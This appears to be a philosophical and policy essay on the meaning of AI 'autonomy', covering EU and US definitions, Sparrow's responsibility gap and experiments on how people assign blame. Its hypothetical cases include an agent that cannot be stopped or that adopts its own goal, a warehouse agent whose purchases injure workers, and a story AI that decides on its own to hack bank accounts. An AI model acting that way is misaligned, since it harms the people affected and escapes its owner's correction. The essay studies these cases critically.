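The engineer and the Kantian can agree on a description of the base case that leaves out the word "autonomous". The agent selects each order, and nobody commands it to. The owner set its goal and could change the task or stop the agent tomorrow. The agent doesn't examine that goal, and it does nothing to keep itself in existence. Since they agree on all this, their dispute about the base case is verbal. Much of the dispute between Ferreira and Totschnig, who reach opposite verdicts on variants (b) and (c), is also verbal. Ferreira warns that common uses of "autonomous" mix up where a goal came from, who owns the system and who retains authority over it. He and Totschnig could agree on all three facts about both variants.

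Some researchers already separate the properties. *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction* names six forms of robot autonomy. Three depend on what people and the robot do while it runs, one on what people did beforehand, and two on the physical and cognitive autonomy the robot shows at work. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, recommends that anyone who calls a military AI autonomous specify which functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits work in practice. A similar description of the warehouse agent would say that it chooses suppliers and carriers by itself but can't borrow money, because its permissions block loans.

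Other disagreements survive the test. Whether a rational agent would ever replace its final goal is a question about how such agents behave, and people can debate it without mentioning autonomy. They can also debate whether anything can matter to a system that isn't alive. Hakli and Mäkelä can restate their doubt about engineered values by asking whether those values are the robot's "own". Even if we drop "own" as well, and say only how the agent got its values and whether it can give them up, we still have to ask whether anyone may fairly blame the agent for acting on them. The answer affects how people should treat it.

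### Family resemblance

Collins, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy: A Family Resemblance Concept?*, suggest that robots and humans needn't share one defining feature to both be called autonomous. The idea comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who pointed out that board games, card games and ball games have no single feature in common. They resemble one another in overlapping ways, as some members of a family may share a nose and others a walk.

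Collins and colleagues argue that an autonomous team of people and robots needs members who depend on one another, share an ultimate goal and can adopt intermediate goals flexibly. This takes social intelligence (the ability to work out what others think and want) and a limited form of authenticity. In their view, a robot can meet these requirements while being autonomous only in a weakened sense that resembles human autonomy. The warehouse agent shows some social intelligence when it persuades the packers to use a different box. It is less clear whether it shares an ultimate goal with them, since it pursues supply for its own sake and they probably work for wages. But few human teams would qualify if every member had to have the same ultimate goal, so the requirement presumably concerns the team's aim.

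The family-resemblance view falls between two others. Yamada puts machines and people on a single scale, while Funk and Coeckelbergh separate a descriptive concept of autonomy from a normative one. A family resemblance requires neither a shared scale nor a strict separation, so the agent can plan and learn like the clerk but, like a thermostat, never question its goal.

The weakness of relying on family resemblance is that resemblances are easy to find. A thermostat resembles the agent and the agent resembles the clerk, and the idea of family resemblance sets no limit on what counts as autonomous. Wittgenstein thought that people could draw a boundary for a special purpose. Gransche (2024), in *Normgiving Technology?*, similarly sees no point in using Kant to correct how engineers use "autonomous", because someone could then correct Kant using Herodotus, who used the word for political independence.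 Gransche wants to keep the meanings apart so that nobody draws a conclusion from one that only follows from another.

### The EU and US definitions

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act includes autonomy in its definition of an AI system, which is "a machine-based system that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". Under the definition, the system may also adapt after deployment, and it infers from its input how to generate outputs for explicit or implicit objectives. These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, can influence physical or virtual environments. Under Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a system with any of these levels of autonomy has "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention.

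The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows changes to nearby definitions, such as "safety component", but none to Article 3(1).

The threshold for autonomy is very low. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat a system as having some independence even if a person must type in every input, provided that nobody controls its output by hand or specifies it exactly. The requirement excludes only systems that work solely under full manual control. The agent in variant (a) therefore meets it as easily as the one in the base case, and so would Bengio's Scientist AI, which only answers questions.

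A thermostat might also meet the Act's autonomy condition, but it isn't an AI system under the Act, because the Act also requires inference. Recital 12 excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. Jennings and colleagues likewise excluded thermostats by how they defined "agent", not "autonomous".

The definition in Article 3(1) doesn't depend on who chose the system's objectives. The Commission says that developers may encode them directly, or that they may arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. It also distinguishes a system's objectives from its intended purpose, which is the use its provider had in mind. In variant (c), the agent's objective changes from supply to freight prices, but its intended purpose is still purchasing and it remains an AI system. The Commission cites ISO/IEC 22989 for the meaning of "inference". If it had also used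 that standard's definition of "autonomous", which requires a system to be able to change its goal or domain of use, Article 3(1) would cover far fewer systems.

The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military purposes. The best-known military definition is in US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised version defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

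The Pentagon's definition covers only how a weapon chooses and attacks targets after it is activated. If we apply it by analogy to purchasing, the agent in the base case is autonomous even though the owner can stop it, but the agent in variant (a) isn't, because she must approve each order. So the agent in variant (a) has autonomy under the EU's definition but not under the Pentagon's. The two definitions don't contradict each other, because the EU uses its definition to decide which software its rules cover, and the Pentagon uses its own to decide which weapons must meet special requirements.

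The directive bans no particular weapon, as the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters (Breaking Defense, 2023). It does require designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (quoted in AP, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). People must also be able to intervene if a weapon starts to operate in unintended ways, according to AGORA's summary, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. A weapon that nobody could stop, like the agent in variant (b), would meet the definition but break this requirement.

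The 2023 wording may not last. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The deadline was 3 September, so anyone relying on the 2023 text should check for a newer one. In July the update was still pending, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* complained that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons. CSIS wants the definition to cover the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. Whether a human "operator" intervenes can depend on what counts as part of the weapon.

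Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes targeting doctrine from April 2026 in which military planners expect to move from systems where a human starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If such a system selected and attacked targets, it would be autonomous under the 2023 definition even if a person monitored it closely. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg News that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This argument is about who starts and who approves an attack, and neither side needs to know whether a weapon chose its own aims.

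The definition can also matter in a contract. AP reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its technology in fully autonomous weapons, while the defense secretary insisted that the military be able to use it in any way the Pentagon considered lawful. If "fully" excludes weapons that an operator can override, those assurances would cover far fewer weapons than the directive's definition does.

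### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A legal definition can settle what "autonomous" means, but it can't as easily settle who is to blame. Spiegel notes that many philosophical traditions connect autonomy with responsibility, because people who determine their own actions have to justify them. Calling a machine autonomous can therefore suggest that the machine, rather than its makers, should be held responsible for what it does.

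Robert Sparrow's 2007 article "Killer Robots" gives the best-known argument that sometimes nobody can be held responsible for what a machine does. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers who could be held responsible when the pilot is an AI.

Sparrow argues that the programmers would be at fault if they had been careless. But if they warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets, or if it learned from experience to choose in ways they couldn't predict, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commander who sent the aircraft accepted a risk, but the more the machine decides for itself, the less his orders determine what it does. Punishing the machine makes no sense unless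 it can suffer or otherwise be a fit subject of punishment. Sparrow adds that a war can be just only if someone can fairly take responsibility for the deaths in it, and he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

He compares the weapon to a child soldier, who is too independent for an officer to control fully but not mature enough to bear full responsibility. His argument needs the weapon to be autonomous enough that other people can't fairly be held responsible for its choices, but not autonomous in the sense that would make it responsible itself. Stated without the word "autonomous", his premises are that people can't predict or control the machine's particular choices and that the machine can't properly be blamed for them. Neither premise requires the machine to set its own goals.

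The warehouse agent could create a similar gap in peacetime. Suppose it hires a new carrier with a clean record, and one of the carrier's drivers, exhausted, runs someone over. The agent's owner didn't pick the carrier, and the agent's maker had never heard of it. One answer is that people can be responsible for releasing something they can't predict, as a dog owner is when she lets a large dog off the lead in a playground. A court can also make the agent's owner compensate the victim without finding her blameworthy, but that leaves open Sparrow's question of whether anyone deserves blame.

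In their 2017 article "Reframing AI Discourse", Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio criticize the way people describe such cases. Computer scientists call a program autonomous when it runs without intervention and its programmers can't foresee everything it will do. Other people hear the word and imagine something like human freedom. Johnson and Verdicchio also use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for overlooking the people involved at every stage of designing and deploying an AI system. On their view, saying that "the AI" hired the carrier leaves out the people who trained it, sold it, gave it a budget and decided that nobody would check its orders.

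The work on autonomy levels supports them. Feng and colleagues call autonomy a design decision that developers carry out through constraints on the model and the user interface. The maker of the warehouse agent could have included the approval step of variant (a). If it left that step out to win customers, it made a decision it can answer for, even though it couldn't have foreseen this carrier or this driver.

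Johnson and Verdicchio are right that people are always involved, but Sparrow can agree. He needs only a case in which everyone took reasonable care and somebody still ought to answer for the outcome. Johnson and Verdicchio's point makes such cases look rarer than talk of autonomous machines suggests, but it doesn't show that there are none. The remaining disagreement is over whether choosing to run a risk makes someone blameworthy for a result they could neither foresee nor prevent, and dropping the word "autonomous" won't settle that.

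### How people assign causes

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five online experiments with UK and US participants to test how people who aren't philosophers judge such cases. Each participant read a short story in which Henry Brown uses a general-purpose AI and someone hacks hundreds of bank accounts. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without each party's contribution.

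In the first experiment, 50 people read that Brown had asked the AI to "generate money quickly" and that the AI had decided on the hacking by itself. On average, they rated the AI at 80 as a cause and Brown at 42. The effect size, which is the average gap between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those gaps, was 0.78. For blame, the AI averaged 78 and Brown 45, with an effect size of 0.66.

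The second experiment varied the AI's autonomy across three groups of 52 to 56 people. In the low condition, Brown chose both the goal and hacking as the means. In the medium condition, he chose the goal and the AI chose the means. In the high condition, the AI chose both. After Brown mentioned that he needed money for a political campaign, the AI concluded that money would bring influence and set out to get some.

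| Condition | Cause: AI | Cause: Brown | Effect size | Blame: AI | Blame: Brown | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 62 | 82 | 0.52 | 47 | 87 | 0.96 |
| Medium | 80 | 51 | 0.69 | 74 | 50 | 0.48 |
| High | 78 | 48 | 0.58 | 73 | 49 | 0.44 |

Participants shifted causality and blame to the AI when it chose the means. Letting it choose the goal as well made no significant difference to any rating. If the same holds for other stories, people's judgments of cause and blame depend on something close to step 1 of the four-step argument, the selection of the action, much more than on whether the AI chooses its goal. But a study with groups of this size could easily miss a small effect. For Brown's rating as a cause, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of 0.4 standard deviations to a rise of 0.2 from the medium to the high condition.

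The large shift between the low and medium conditions also has more than one possible explanation. The low story describes Brown as malicious and has him order a crime, whereas in the medium story he makes an innocent request. He may get less blame in the medium condition because he meant no harm, regardless of how autonomous the AI is. The medium and high stories also describe the AI as acting "autonomously", and the low story doesn't. Separating the effect of the word from the effect of the facts would require telling the same story with and without the word.

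In the third experiment, with 160 people, the man and the AI swapped roles. When Brown received a vague request for money from an AI and decided to hack the bank, participants rated his blame at 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision (effect size 0.94). People therefore don't treat an AI that chooses its means the same way they treat a person who does.

The fourth experiment, with 159 people in the analysis, added the AI's developer, a company that had either ignored a warning from its own safety tests or failed to test properly. Participants rated the company as a major cause in both versions. In the version where the AI chose the means, mentioning the company significantly lowered Brown's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. In the fifth experiment, with 160 people, the story split the AI into a language model that planned and a tool that acted. When the AI chose the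 means, Brown's average rating as a cause was 25, compared with 51 when the story presented the AI as one system.

In these last results, people readily held a developer responsible once a story mentioned one, so the talk of autonomous AI that Johnson and Verdicchio complain about doesn't completely hide the developer's role. But the first three stories left the developer out, so participants couldn't rate the developer. The fifth experiment also suggests that a more technical description of the machine can make the human user seem less important, even when he makes the same request.

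Carro and Lagnado found that participants still held humans responsible when the AI chose the means, and they think this runs counter to the responsibility gap. But Sparrow's claim is about whether holding someone responsible would be fair, and people can blame someone unfairly. The developer in these stories had also been negligent, whereas Sparrow's argument depends on cases where nobody was. The researchers didn't ask participants whether the AI was autonomous or whether its goal was its own, so we can't infer from the results which definition fits ordinary speech. In the first experiment, about 20 percent of participants' explanations mentioned autonomy, and 26 percent mentioned intention or foreseeability.

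### Assigned goals and self-generated goals

The bank in these stories loses millions of dollars whether Brown or the AI set the goal. This counts against the view, suggested by Etzioni's calculator comparison, that a machine becomes dangerous only when it acts for its own purposes.

There is a good reason to worry more about self-generated goals than about assigned ones. An owner who assigns a goal knows roughly what to expect and can assign another if the results are bad. If the agent chooses its own goal, she is less able to predict what it will do, and it may see no reason to accept a new instruction.

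An agent can do great harm even with an assigned goal if nobody is supervising it, as the security incidents of 2026 showed. Mitchell and colleagues argue against building fully autonomous AI agents, though they note that AI agents aren't known to have the beliefs and desires that philosophers usually require for agency. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of published definitions, describes a scale of autonomy on which even level 1 carries the risk that people will rely on the system too much.

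Suppose the warehouse agent cuts costs by buying oversized boxes that strain the packers' backs. In the base case, the owner hears about the first injuries in May and forbids the boxes. In variant (b) she can't forbid them, and the injuries continue until December, although the agent is pursuing the goal she gave it. The agent in variant (c) has a goal of its own, but she can cut off its budget once she notices the bills for freight data. Variant (b) is more dangerous than variant (c), so an agent can be dangerous even when it didn't generate its own goal. Where the goal came from matters less for risk than what the agent can do, whether its goal fits what people want, and whether someone will notice a problem and can stop it in time.

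Self-generated goals still add a separate danger, because they make advance checks less useful. In January, a safety inspector could work out what might go wrong if an agent pursued low costs too hard, and she might well think of the boxes. She couldn't do this for a goal the agent won't adopt until August, so she would have to rely on the owner's ability to stop the agent.
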